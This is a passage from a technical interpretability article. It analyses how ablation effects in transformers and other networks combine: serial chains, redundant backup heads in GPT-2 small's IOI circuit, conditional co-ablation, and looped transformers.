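The contributions of A and B add up to 8 in the intact run. Ablating either one alone does 3 units of damage, and ablating both does 4, so the interaction is −2. This interaction could not be detected from the intact run because the later head was inactive there. Cutting only the direct connections from A and B to the logits avoids the problem, since the later head then receives its normal input. With the final scale fixed, the effects of direct cuts add exactly in the logits, but this follows from arithmetic and doesn't show how the model responds to losing a head.

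Even the effects of direct cuts need not add when they are measured by loss. For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and two paths each increase the correct token's logit lead by 3. The loss is 0.002 with both paths, 0.049 with one and 0.693 with neither. Cutting either path raises the loss by about 0.05, while cutting both raises it by 0.69, so the damage is strongly super-additive even though the logit contributions add exactly. The percentages in the factual-recall table are changes in loss, so adding them could give a poor estimate of the effect of a joint cut.

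The mechanisms may also share earlier steps. Subject heads and mixed heads both read a representation of the subject that early MLPs build, so ablating those MLPs would weaken both. Sharing may increase with model size. Chughtai and colleagues often found relation heads that favoured the right answer in Pythia-6.9b, but rarely in the smaller model. One such head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation tokens. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same set of sports for every athlete. Its contribution was still a separate term in the final sum, but part of it depended on subject information that had earlier moved to the relation tokens.

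### Predicting the effect of random ablations

To test directly whether damage is additive, researchers can ablate many components at once and compare the result with a sum of individual scores. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did this mainly for image classifiers. They set a random fraction of a network's components to zero and recorded the output on one image, measured as the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. After repeating this tens of thousands of times, they used linear regression to score each component so that the scores of the components still in place would sum to a prediction of the output.

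In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images, the components were 2,306 convolutional filters (small pattern detectors that scan the image), and each trial removed 10% of them. On new random sets of the same size, predicted and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation fell only to 0.70 with 12.5% of the filters removed and to 0.68 with 15% removed. In a ResNet-50 trained on the larger ImageNet dataset, with 5% of its 22,720 filters removed, the correlation was 0.65. Shah and colleagues report that the method also predicts ablation effects in a vision transformer and in two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

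They describe the linear model as plainly misspecified, since the networks are highly nonlinear, but wanted to see how well it would do anyway. A correlation of 0.65 accounts for roughly 42% of the variation between random sets. Some of the remainder is probably estimation error, because the regression estimated 22,720 scores from 100,000 trials, and the rest reflects interactions.

One of their baselines tests additivity more directly. It adds up the effects of ablating each filter alone, and so predicts that D(S) equals the sum of the single-filter damages. On the ResNet-50, its correlation with the actual outputs was 0.34, about half that of the fitted scores. A sum of fitted scores can therefore predict joint ablations moderately well even when the sum of single damages predicts them badly.

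The reason is that regression absorbs some of the interactions into the scores. Suppose that the damage consists only of single effects and pairwise interactions, and that each trial removes every component independently with probability q. The best-fitting score for component A is then

score(A) = D(A) + q × (sum of A's interactions with all other components)

The fitted score for A is the average effect of removing A when a fraction q of the other components are already missing. With 5% of 22,720 filters removed, about 1,136 others are missing, so many small interactions can add up to a large difference from A's effect in the intact model. The score is therefore a poor substitute for that effect, and a good linear fit doesn't show that the damage from removing components individually adds up to the damage from removing them together.

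A regression can also fit well overall but miss a few strong interactions. For example, a network might have 200 components whose removal does 1 unit of damage each, adding perfectly, plus two that form an OR gate, where removing both does 10 units of damage but removing either alone does none. Each trial removes every component with probability 5%. The regression gives the two OR components a score of 0.5 each, so it predicts 1 unit of damage from removing both, a tenth of the actual damage. Its predictions still correlate at 0.99 with the actual damage across trials, because both OR components are missing in only one trial in 400 and the other 200 components account for nearly all the variation.

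Correlation also ignores scale, so it would still be 1 if every random set did twice the predicted damage. And random sets rarely contain many components that do the same job. In their co-ablation study, Gong and colleagues found that ablating a random control set of heads had roughly additive effects, unlike ablating the heads and backups they were investigating.

Deliberately chosen sets are a harder test. Shah and colleagues used the fitted scores to pick eight of the ResNet-50's filters whose removal should lower accuracy on the class "chain-link fence". Accuracy on that class fell from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy held steady. In a network with a planted backdoor, where a small blue square in the image caused wrong answers, removing 25 filters raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. The scores evidently predict the direction of the effect for sets chosen to have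 a large joint effect, but these experiments didn't check whether the size of the effect matched the sum of the scores.

In the one-layer language model, the effects of removing single connections add up to roughly 15% more than the effect of all the connections together. Turner and colleagues rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, MLP units and logits, then measured the average change in loss from removing each of 7,765 randomly sampled connections alone. Scaled up to the whole model, these changes sum to about 5.7 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms). All the connections together improve the loss by about 4.9 nats over random guessing.

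That is closer than one might expect, but it is weak evidence that the effects add pair by pair. A few connections supply most of the total, so the estimate could easily shift with another sample. Serial connections also raise the sum, because cutting any link in a helpful chain removes the same contribution. Redundant connections lower it, and the two errors may partly cancel.

### How common ADDER gates are

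Chen and colleagues estimated how much of a circuit is additive by counting the ADDER, AND and OR connections in GPT-2 small. They used three tasks: IOI, completing a year so that a war ends after it began, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject.

Even in this one small model, there is no single figure for how common additive wiring is, because the share of ADDER connections depended heavily on how Chen and colleagues searched for the circuit. A method that tests connections one by one and keeps every connection above a threshold found nearly equal numbers of the three types. A method that learns which connections to keep found far more ADDER connections than AND or OR connections. A third, which estimates effects from gradients, found few OR connections. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the methods divide an effect among connections. If an AND gate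 with two connections has an effect of 0.8, each connection is assigned only 0.4, and a method that ranks connections individually may discard both.

Chen and colleagues' result on importance was more consistent. Replacing the inputs to whole ADDER gates changed the output most, while replacing the inputs to AND and OR gates had smaller effects that were similar to each other. They conclude that ADDER gates form the main framework of the circuit.

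Their definitions probably favour that conclusion. An ADDER gate can have just one sender, whereas AND and OR gates need at least two, so a single important connection counts as additive even when there is no other connection to combine with. A connection is also labelled ADDER when both noising and denoising detect it. Strong connections are more likely to meet this condition, even if they interact somewhat with their neighbours. This selection may partly explain why ADDER gates have a larger effect.

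The ADDER gates in the IOI circuit tend to span many layers and often take input from MLPs. One of them combines the three name movers at the output, where the connection from each head contributes a separate amount. Ablating all three heads does little damage, but this does not contradict the ADDER label, which applies only to those connections. Ablating the heads themselves also brings in the backup name movers.

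## Serial paths: why the second cut costs little

The name movers of the IOI circuit write to the output in parallel, but they depend on a chain of earlier heads for information about which name to avoid. Ablating one link in this chain removes or weakens the signal that the next link would have carried. Ablating the next link as well therefore reduces performance less than ablating it in the intact model would, so the interaction is negative.

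Suppose an induction head A sends the position of the first "John" to an S-Inhibition head B. Ablating B means replacing its output with what it writes on a sentence with three different names. That output carries no information about a repeated name, so the logit difference falls. If the experimenter ablates A first, B no longer receives the position. Its output then already resembles what it would write on a sentence without a repeated name, so replacing it changes little.

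The interaction is the same whichever cut comes first. If the experimenter ablates B first, A still writes the position but B no longer passes it on, so ablating A also has a smaller effect than it would with B intact.

### The chain formula

Suppose a behaviour's output Y depends on a serial path through A and then B. Ablating A alone leaves a fraction rA of Y, and ablating B alone leaves a fraction rB. If each ablation reduces the output by the same factor whether or not the other component is intact, ablating both leaves a fraction rA × rB.

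D(A) = Y(1 − rA)

D(B) = Y(1 − rB)

D(A and B) = Y(1 − rA × rB)

I(A,B) = Y(1 − rA × rB) − Y(1 − rA) − Y(1 − rB) = −Y(1 − rA)(1 − rB)

For example, let Y be 10, rA 0.5 and rB 0.2. Ablating A alone removes 5 units, and ablating B alone removes 8. Ablating both leaves 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 unit, so the joint damage is 9. The separate damages add up to 13, so the interaction is 9 − 13 = −4.

Ablating A leaves 5 units, and ablating B then removes 4 units instead of the 8 it removes alone. In general, the second cut removes its usual amount multiplied by the fraction that the first cut left. It removes nothing after a complete cut and nearly its full amount after a slight one.

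The formula can also be written as I(A,B) = −D(A) × D(B) / Y, which uses only the damage from each single cut and the intact score. For the two-block linear network with weights of 1, it gives the same result as the shared-path rule. In that network, Y is 4 and each cut leaves half of it, so the interaction is −4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −1.

### Longer chains and ways around a link

If a chain has n links and no way around any of them, completely cutting any one link does the same damage, Y. The damage from cutting each link separately adds up to nY, but cutting all the links together still does only Y, which is 1/n of the sum. For a chain of four links, such as a previous-token head, an induction head, an S-Inhibition head and a name mover, the fraction would be a quarter.

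The effects of partial cuts overlap less than those of complete cuts. The table shows the results of four cuts that each leave the same fraction of the signal, with Y again at 10.

| Fraction left by each cut | Sum of the four damages | Joint damage | Joint damage as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 9.4 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3.4 | 86% |

Four heads can therefore form a perfect chain and still have almost additive ablation effects if each ablation removes only a tenth of the signal. Ablations with such small effects are common in transformers, because several heads often contribute to the same step and ablating one leaves the others in place.

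A bypass around one link also shrinks the overlap. Suppose A supplies all 10 units of the output, 4 through B and 6 around it. Completely ablating A lowers the output by 10, ablating B lowers it by 4, and ablating both lowers it by 10. The interaction is −4, compared with −10 if everything had gone through B. The chain formula still works, with rB at 0.6.

The formula fails when the bypass goes around the whole chain. Suppose 6 units pass through A and then B, and another 4 reach the output without passing through either. Ablating A, B or both removes the same 6 units, so the interaction is −6. With rA = rB = 0.4, the formula gives only −3.6, because it wrongly applies the second cut to the 4 units that bypass the chain. The formula gives the right answer when applied only to the 6 units in the chain.

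### Thirty-six serial pairs in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the four S-Inhibition heads of the IOI circuit interact with the nine heads that detect the repeated name. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each containing one ordinary IOI sentence and one sentence built from the same template with three different names. To ablate a head, they replaced its output on the IOI sentence with its output on the other sentence.

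The nine detecting heads are in layers 0 to 6 and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so information can flow only from the detecting heads to the S-Inhibition heads. All 36 pairs had a negative interaction, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The table gives the interactions, with the damage from ablating each head alone in brackets.

| Detecting head | 7.3 (0.51) | 7.9 (0.99) | 8.6 (1.21) | 8.10 (0.96) |
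|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token 0.1 (0.18) | −0.012 | −0.049 | −0.050 | −0.036 |
| Duplicate-token 0.10 (0.17) | −0.043 | −0.051 | −0.060 | −0.027 |
| Duplicate-token 3.0 (0.54) | −0.064 | −0.099 | −0.167 | −0.116 |
| Previous-token 2.2 (0.06) | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.031 | −0.013 |
| Previous-token 4.11 (0.45) | −0.037 | −0.127 | −0.252 | −0.079 |
| Induction 5.5 (1.08) | −0.067 | −0.240 | −0.503 | −0.203 |
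| Induction 5.8 (0.11) | −0.046 | −0.072 | −0.087 | −0.018 |
| Induction 5.9 (0.38) | −0.023 | −0.099 | −0.162 | −0.118 |
| Induction 6.9 (0.44) | −0.025 | −0.131 | −0.295 | −0.069 |

The strongest interaction, −0.503, is between induction head 5.5 and S-Inhibition head 8.6. Ablating 5.5 causes damage of 1.08 in the intact model but only a further 0.58 once 8.6 is ablated. At the other extreme, previous-token head 2.2 and S-Inhibition head 7.3 have an interaction of −0.004. Ablating them separately causes damage that adds up to 0.564, and ablating them together causes 0.560, so their effects are additive for most practical purposes.

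This is good evidence that the detecting heads work partly through the S-Inhibition heads, especially since Wang and colleagues had already traced that link by path patching. These four heads interact positively with the negative name movers, which oppose the right answer, so the consistent sign here is not just how they interact with every head. But for most of the 36 pairs, each head keeps well over half of its effect after the other is ablated, so the second cut seldom has a negligible effect.

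### Why the interactions differ so much in size

The largest interaction is about 126 times the smallest. Much of that range comes from differences in how much each head matters on its own. When the chain formula is written in terms of single damages, the interaction is proportional to their product, which is about 44 times as large for heads 5.5 and 8.6 as for heads 2.2 and 7.3.

The formula predicts each of the 36 interactions from the single damages, with Y set to 3.56, the average logit difference that Wang and colleagues measured on their own larger sample. The predictions correlate with the measurements at 0.87, and 28 of the 36 are within a factor of two. They total −3.52, and the measurements total −3.49. The totals match this closely partly by luck, because the errors for individual pairs cancel and a different value of Y would shift every prediction, though it wouldn't change the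 correlation.

When each head is ablated alone, the damages add up to 3.67 for the four S-Inhibition heads and 3.42 for the nine detecting heads. Each sum is about as large as the model's whole logit difference. Adding all 13 damages gives about twice that difference, because most of the signal passes through both stages and is counted twice.

The formula would hold for every pair if each S-Inhibition head relied on the nine detecting heads in the same proportions. The exceptions suggest that the proportions differ. For induction head 6.9, the formula predicts −0.15 with S-Inhibition head 8.6 and −0.06 with 7.3, but the measured values are −0.295 and −0.025. This would make sense if 8.6 gets more of its information from 6.9 than 7.3 does. Induction head 5.8 is a more extreme case. Ablating 8.6 reduces 5.8's small effect from 0.106 to 0.019, a drop of 82%, whereas the formula predicts 34%.

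Besides uneven wiring, another possible cause is that attention does not respond in proportion to its input. The S-Inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend. If the first cut already shifts a name mover's attention a lot, the second may have less left to change, or it may push attention past a point where performance drops quickly. Pairwise damages alone can't distinguish these effects from differences in wiring.

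### A chain of MLPs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on a task about years. A prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a two-digit number above 32. They scored the model by its average logit for correct endings minus its average logit for incorrect endings. To ablate an MLP, they replaced its output with its average output over prompts in which the first year ended in 01.

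Earlier work by Hanna and colleagues described these MLPs as a chain in which each one relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. In a pure chain, every serial pair should interact negatively. MLP 0 interacted negatively with each of the next three MLPs (−0.29, −0.39 and −0.36). MLPs 1 and 3 interacted much more weakly (−0.04).

MLP 2 didn't fit the chain, since its interactions with MLPs 1 and 3 were positive, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute to overlapping functions. Two components can thus be in series and also do some of the same work. Overlap of signal along the chain lowers the interaction, the ability to compensate raises it, and the measured interaction is the net effect. The interaction between MLPs 1 and 3 could be so close to zero because these two effects nearly cancel, though nobody has measured them separately.

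Using outputs from individual prompts instead of averages gave all six interactions the same signs, and similar sizes.

### Ablating an induction circuit in stages

A previous-token head and an induction head form a two-step chain that lets a model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, a behaviour called induction. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) ablated a group of heads containing this chain, as a whole and in parts.

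Wang found the group from the weights of GPT-2 small, without running the model on any task. For each pair of heads in different layers, he measured the overlap between the directions the earlier head writes to and those the later head reads from. He then linked the pairs with unusually high overlap and divided the resulting network into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that behaved most like induction heads in a separate test. It also contained previous-token head 4.11, which writes into the keys of all five more strongly than any other head does.

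The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so any improvement on the second block must come from copying. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, and it was 12.40 nats in the intact model. Wang ablated each head by replacing what it copied with the average value over such texts.

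| Heads ablated | Number of heads | Induction gain destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| Rest of the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the rest of the community | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

The effects of ablating the stages do not add, and whether their sum is too high or too low depends on how the heads are grouped. Ablating the induction heads destroys 60.8%, and ablating the other 25 heads in the community destroys 72.9%. These sum to 133.7%, but ablating all 30 heads destroys 94.7%, an interaction of −39.0 percentage points. Within the group of 25, the effects are strongly super-additive. Ablating head 4.11 and the remaining 24 heads separately destroys a total of only 15.4%, but ablating them together destroys 72.9%, an interaction of +57.5 points.

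If the community is divided into all three parts, the two effects partly cancel. The separate figures total 76.2%, 18.5 points less than the joint effect. Wang notes this gap and takes it as a sign of redundancy. That is reasonable for the 25 heads, since a chain of helpful links cannot make the joint effect larger than the sum. But the three-way total hides the large overlap between those heads and the induction heads.

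The overlap resembles that of a chain. Ablating the induction heads leaves 39.2% of the gain and ablating the other 25 heads leaves 27.1%, so the chain formula predicts an interaction of −44 points, fairly close to the measured −39. This agreement is weak evidence for a chain, because removing all copying destroys about 100% of the gain. Since the separate losses add up to 133.7%, the interaction must be about −34 points or lower whether or not the two sets form a chain.

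The 25 heads are not a clearly separate earlier stage either, because the community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers and includes name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which come after all the induction heads. The 13.5% figure for the other 24 heads is also uncertain, because one of five random sets matched to them in size and layers destroyed 36.1%. Random sets matched to the 25 heads or to the whole community never destroyed more than 5%, so those two results are much more reliable.

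Results from other models show that the overlap can't be assumed. In some, a few of the five most induction-like heads were outside the community, so the table counts only those inside it. The table omits GPT-Neo-125M, where ablating layer-matched random sets removed almost as much of the gain as ablating the community.

| Model | Induction heads in the community | Rest of the community | Whole community | Interaction, in points |
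|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | −39.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | +13.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.0% | 102.0% | 108.5% | +5.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 18.5% | 92.1% | 86.2% | −24.4 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 35.7% | 96.9% | 97.1% | −35.5 |

In GPT-2 medium and large, ablating the induction heads alone had almost no effect, presumably because other heads could compensate. Adding the separate effects of the two ablations therefore counted little damage twice, and the interaction was positive. The result for GPT-2 large is less reliable because its community has 184 heads, and ablating them also badly damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text.

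### Layers that run in series with themselves

A looped transformer passes the residual stream through the same layers several times, so each layer is in series with its own later runs. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ablated information at different points in two such models. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a core of four layers that ran 16 times in these tests, and two closing layers.

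These ablations removed directions from the residual stream instead of disabling heads or MLPs. The narrow version removed one direction associated with a concept in the prompt. Wang and Reid found this direction by calculating how a change to the stream at that depth affects a later state, averaged over 1,000 texts. The wide version removed the ten directions that best reconstructed the stream at each position. They scored each ablation by how many of the model's previously correct answers stayed correct. In Huginn, they cut the stream in windows of roughly two runs of the core.

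| Model and place of ablation | Answers kept, one direction | Answers kept, ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, last three windows | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Huginn, last window only | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Ouro, loops 2 to 4 | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |

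Removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer in either model. Removing ten random directions left 26 of 28 answers correct in Huginn and 37 of 42 in Ouro. The damage therefore comes mainly from losing the relevant information.

In Huginn, ablating the last window did as much damage as ablating all three, and ablating the earlier window alone did almost none. With one direction removed, the separate losses are 0 and 11 answers and the joint loss is 11. The effects are therefore additive, unlike those in a chain where the first cut leaves nothing for the others to remove. In the chain formula, the earlier cut leaves the whole signal intact, so it does no damage that could overlap with the later cut's.

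Huginn feeds the encoded prompt back into its core at every run, bypassing the stream, so later runs can recompute the information lost in a cut. Wang and Reid tested this by replacing the encoded prompt with a different one partway through. The final answer changed to suit the new prompt in all 30 trials, including those where the switch came after 12 of the 16 runs. The old answer faded from the stream within about two runs. A cut to the stream therefore has a lasting effect only if too few runs remain to recompute what was lost.

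Ouro also recovered from an early cut if the cut was narrow. Removing one direction in loop 2 changed none of the 42 answers, although the same cut in loop 4 lost 10. Wang and Reid attribute the recovery to later loops recomputing the missing information from the rest of the stream. They observed this in a related experiment, where they replaced one concept with another in loop 2 only. In the trials where the final answer did not change, the answer that fits the new concept rose to a median rank of 7 among all tokens by the end of loop 2. By the end of loop 4 it had fallen to 44, and the original answer was back in first place.

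The wide cut removed too much for the later loops to rebuild. It lost 36 of the model's 42 correct answers when applied in loop 2 and all 42 when applied in loop 4. These losses add up to 78, but cutting loops 2 to 4 together lost only 42, because the loop 4 cut alone left no correct answers for the loop 2 cut to remove. The interaction between the two cuts is therefore −36 answers. When only one direction was removed, the loop 2 cut did no damage by itself, so there was no overlap with the damage from loop 4. The two loops are in series in both tests, so whether their damage overlaps depends on how much of the signal each cut removes and how much the layers in between can restore.

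## Redundant parallel paths: when the joint cut costs more than the sum

Cutting one of two redundant paths does more damage if the other has already been cut, because the signal has no alternative route. In a serial chain, a second cut does little further damage because the first has already removed the signal.

The extreme case, an OR gate, can arise in two ways. Both paths may be active at once and supply more than the output can use, or one path may produce the output while the other stays inactive until the first fails.

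### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, names these two cases using terms from the philosophy of causation. Ablation relies on a counterfactual test, by which A causes B if B would not have happened without A. In an example of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this test neither throw caused the break. In preemption, Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if she had missed.

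The table translates both cases into a network with an output of 10.

| Case | What A and B send in the intact model | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | Damage from cutting A with B held at its intact output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 10 each, into an output capped at 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Preemption | A sends 10; B sends 0, but sends 10 once A is gone | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Single and joint ablations give the same three damages under overdetermination and preemption, but freezing B at its intact output while A is ablated distinguishes the two cases. Under overdetermination, B sends the same signal with or without A, so freezing it makes no difference. Under preemption, B has to change its output to replace A, and freezing it prevents that.

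Overdetermination needs a nonlinear readout, though not necessarily a hard cap. Suppose A and B send a and b units to a component whose output is f(a + b). The interaction is then

I(A,B) = f(a) + f(b) − f(a + b) − f(0)

which is positive whenever f has diminishing returns. For example, if f(x) is the base-2 logarithm of 1 + x and both signals are 3, the output is 2.81. Cutting either signal lowers it by 0.81 and cutting both lowers it by 2.81, so the interaction is +1.19.

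Preemption can happen even in a linear network. Suppose B writes 10 units minus whatever A writes. While A writes 10, B writes nothing, and the path through A and B contributes −10. The shared-path rule then gives an interaction of +10. A and B are serial by the strict definition, because A's signal has to reach B to keep it inactive. They are parallel only in the looser sense that each has its own sufficient route to the output.

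Mueller expects preempted components to be easier to find than overdetermined ones, since an experimenter can ablate the components already known to matter and look for new ones. Overdetermined components offer no obvious starting point. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 joint ablations, and testing every set of three takes 487,344. According to Mueller, ordinary ablation does reveal the active path under preemption, but that holds only if the backup is imperfect, because with a perfect backup, ablating the active path does no damage either.

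When Mueller wrote in 2024, backup heads were a known example of preemption in language models, but nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller thought that when an effect had several causes, their contributions would usually add up and each would be measurable.

### How the backup name movers came to light

Wang and colleagues found the name mover heads by path patching their direct connections to the logits, which prevented later heads from compensating for the change. They found the backup heads only when they ablated all three name movers together.

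Wang and colleagues then selected the eight heads that belonged to no other class and whose direct effect on the logit difference exceeded a 2% threshold with the name movers removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described this choice as arbitrary and that the eight are a mixed group. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and write both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and favours that name, while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

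The threshold applied to each head's effect after the knockout, not to the increase in that effect, so a head that had the same modest effect before and after could qualify as a backup.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues measure the growth itself. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set S of heads already known to produce a behaviour, called the primary set. For every other head u, it compares two effects on the model's logits z:

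effect of u in the intact model = z(intact) − z(u ablated)

effect of u without S = z(S ablated) − z(S and u ablated)

Each effect is a list of logit changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. To reduce the list to one number, Gong and colleagues compute the variance of the changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and average over prompts. Changing every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives a variance of zero. The score for head u is the variance of its effect without S minus the variance of its effect in the intact model. A high score means that removing u matters much more once S is gone.

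For the three name movers, this leaves 141 candidate heads. Scoring them all takes 283 zero-ablation settings, each run on 96 prompts.

The case for removing S first rests on a proof by example. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. Let b be the activation of a backup and n that of an irrelevant head, both equal to 1 in the intact model. The output is

q + (1 − q)b

When q is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the values of the backup head b and the irrelevant head n. Both heads have the same activation, ablating either one doesn't change the output, and neither does changing it slightly. Any score based only on these three facts must therefore rate the two heads equally. When q is 0, the output equals b, so ablating the backup head removes the whole output, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

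The activation of b is 1 throughout, so Gong and colleagues' term "dormant" describes only its lack of effect. The formula can be rewritten as 1 − (1 − q)(1 − b), in which the two paths are interchangeable. In Mueller's terms, the example is overdetermination at least as much as preemption. The proof therefore applies to both kinds of redundancy, and a high score doesn't indicate which is present.

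A second result describes what the comparison captures. The effect of u without S is the joint effect of S and u minus the effect of S alone. Each of these expands into single effects, pairwise interactions and higher-order terms, as in the formula for three components. Every term that leaves out u appears in both expansions and cancels. If S consists of p1, p2 and p3, subtracting u's own single effect leaves

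I(u,p1) + I(u,p2) + I(u,p3) + I(u,p1,p2) + I(u,p1,p3) + I(u,p2,p3) + I(u,p1,p2,p3)

This sum equals I(S,u), with S treated as one component and the interaction computed for every logit. The identity holds for any network, so it is not evidence of redundancy, but it lets us measure the total of the interactions of all orders with one comparison instead of measuring each separately. Using only the three pairwise terms requires 567 ablation settings and identifies the backups almost as well.

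The score compares magnitudes and ignores direction, so it is not an interaction. A head whose effect changes from harmful to helpful can have a large positive interaction and still score below zero if the new effect is smaller in magnitude than the old one. A head that becomes more harmful without S scores high.

### Eleven heads that do more together

Gong and colleagues tested the eleven name movers and backups on IOI prompts from a single template, where the intact logit difference was 2.57.

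| Heads ablated | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects are additive or slightly sub-additive. The excess comes entirely from combining the groups, whose interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Effects in the random control set, also of eleven heads, were roughly additive, so the number of heads ablated does not explain the excess.

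In the intact model, the name movers directly contribute 2.52 units to the logit difference, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. Without the name movers, the backups contribute 1.68 and the other heads +0.39. The backups therefore gain 1.11 units and the other heads 1.17, so the documented backups provide only about half of the compensation for the missing name movers. Some of the rest probably comes from the negative name movers, which suppress "Mary" less when the name movers aren't promoting it.

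With the name movers ablated, freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the backups instead lowered it by 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28), so their ordinary output contributes the remaining 0.45, compared with 0.30 in the intact model. About 0.57 of the +0.72 interaction therefore comes from the backups changing their output, and 0.15 from their ordinary output mattering more without the name movers. The redundancy is mostly preemption, with a smaller part that looks like overdetermination or a response by later heads.

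The response is also gradual. Ablating one backup caused average damage of 0.046 in the intact model, 0.059 with one name mover missing, 0.083 with two and 0.102 with three. The damage rose similarly when Gong and colleagues weakened all three name movers in steps. Randomly chosen heads showed no such rise.

### Finding the backups by their growth

Gong and colleagues then checked whether their score ranks the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidates. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a head randomly chosen from the other 133.

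| Ranking | Requires the primary set | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from ablating each head alone | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | No | 0.665 |
| Size of each head's effect without the name movers | Yes | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 |
| How closely a head's activity tracks that of the name movers | Yes | 0.93 |

The subtraction clearly matters, since ranking heads by their effect without the name movers does much worse than ranking them by growth. But the comparison with 0.665 understates how informative the intact model is, because the gradient-based score doesn't use the identity of the name movers. The activity measure in the last row uses that information and nearly matches conditional co-ablation without ablating anything. Ranking heads by their attention to "Mary" from the end of the sentence is even simpler and gives 0.96, though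 it requires knowing what a name mover does. The proof covers perfectly dormant heads described one at a time, while real backup heads leave recognizable traces in the intact model.

Even at 0.941, only four of the eight backups are among the eight highest-scoring heads, and two are not in the top 20.

The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the name movers in depth, damage and overall effect on the output. When the method started from those sets, its average score for finding the backups was 0.40, worse than chance. It scored 0.688 when it started from the S-Inhibition heads.

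The test is partly circular, because the backup labels came from a knockout of the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues built a second set of labels from attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model. The second set contained five heads, three of them documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, and ablating each head alone scored 0.444.

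Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranks highest caused a drop of 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27, an uncertain estimate, for random heads. Freezing the top eight from the gradient-based ranking caused a larger drop of 1.36, though none of them is a documented backup. Much of the repair evidently runs through heads that nobody has labelled as backups.

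### Which backups respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report results for each backup head separately, using the same prompt pairs and replacement outputs as their tests of the S-Inhibition heads. The table gives the damage from ablating each backup head, both in the intact model and in the model with the three name movers already ablated.

| Backup | Behaves like a name mover | Damage, intact model | Damage without name movers | Interaction |
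|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| 10.10 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 9.7 | No | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| 10.2 | No | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| 11.2 | No | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |
| 11.9 | No | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |

Three of the four heads that behave like name movers barely respond to ablating the name movers. The largest responses come from head 10.2, which writes both names, and head 11.2, which normally favours the wrong name. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that eight spare name movers take over when the originals are removed.

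This result conflicts less with those of Gong and colleagues than it first appears, because they mostly report averages over the eight heads. The group also becomes more important in the table, where average damage rises from 0.06 in the intact model to 0.19 without the name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.2 account for about 80% of that growth, which the average doesn't show. Gong and colleagues examine only one backup individually, head 10.6, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21. It is also the only one of the four heads that clearly responds in the table.

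The outputs of the two backups in layer 9, 9.0 and 9.7, stay exactly the same when the name movers are ablated. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer and 10.0 is in a later one, so nothing they write can reach these backups. The two backups could have passed the 2% threshold only because it didn't require growth.

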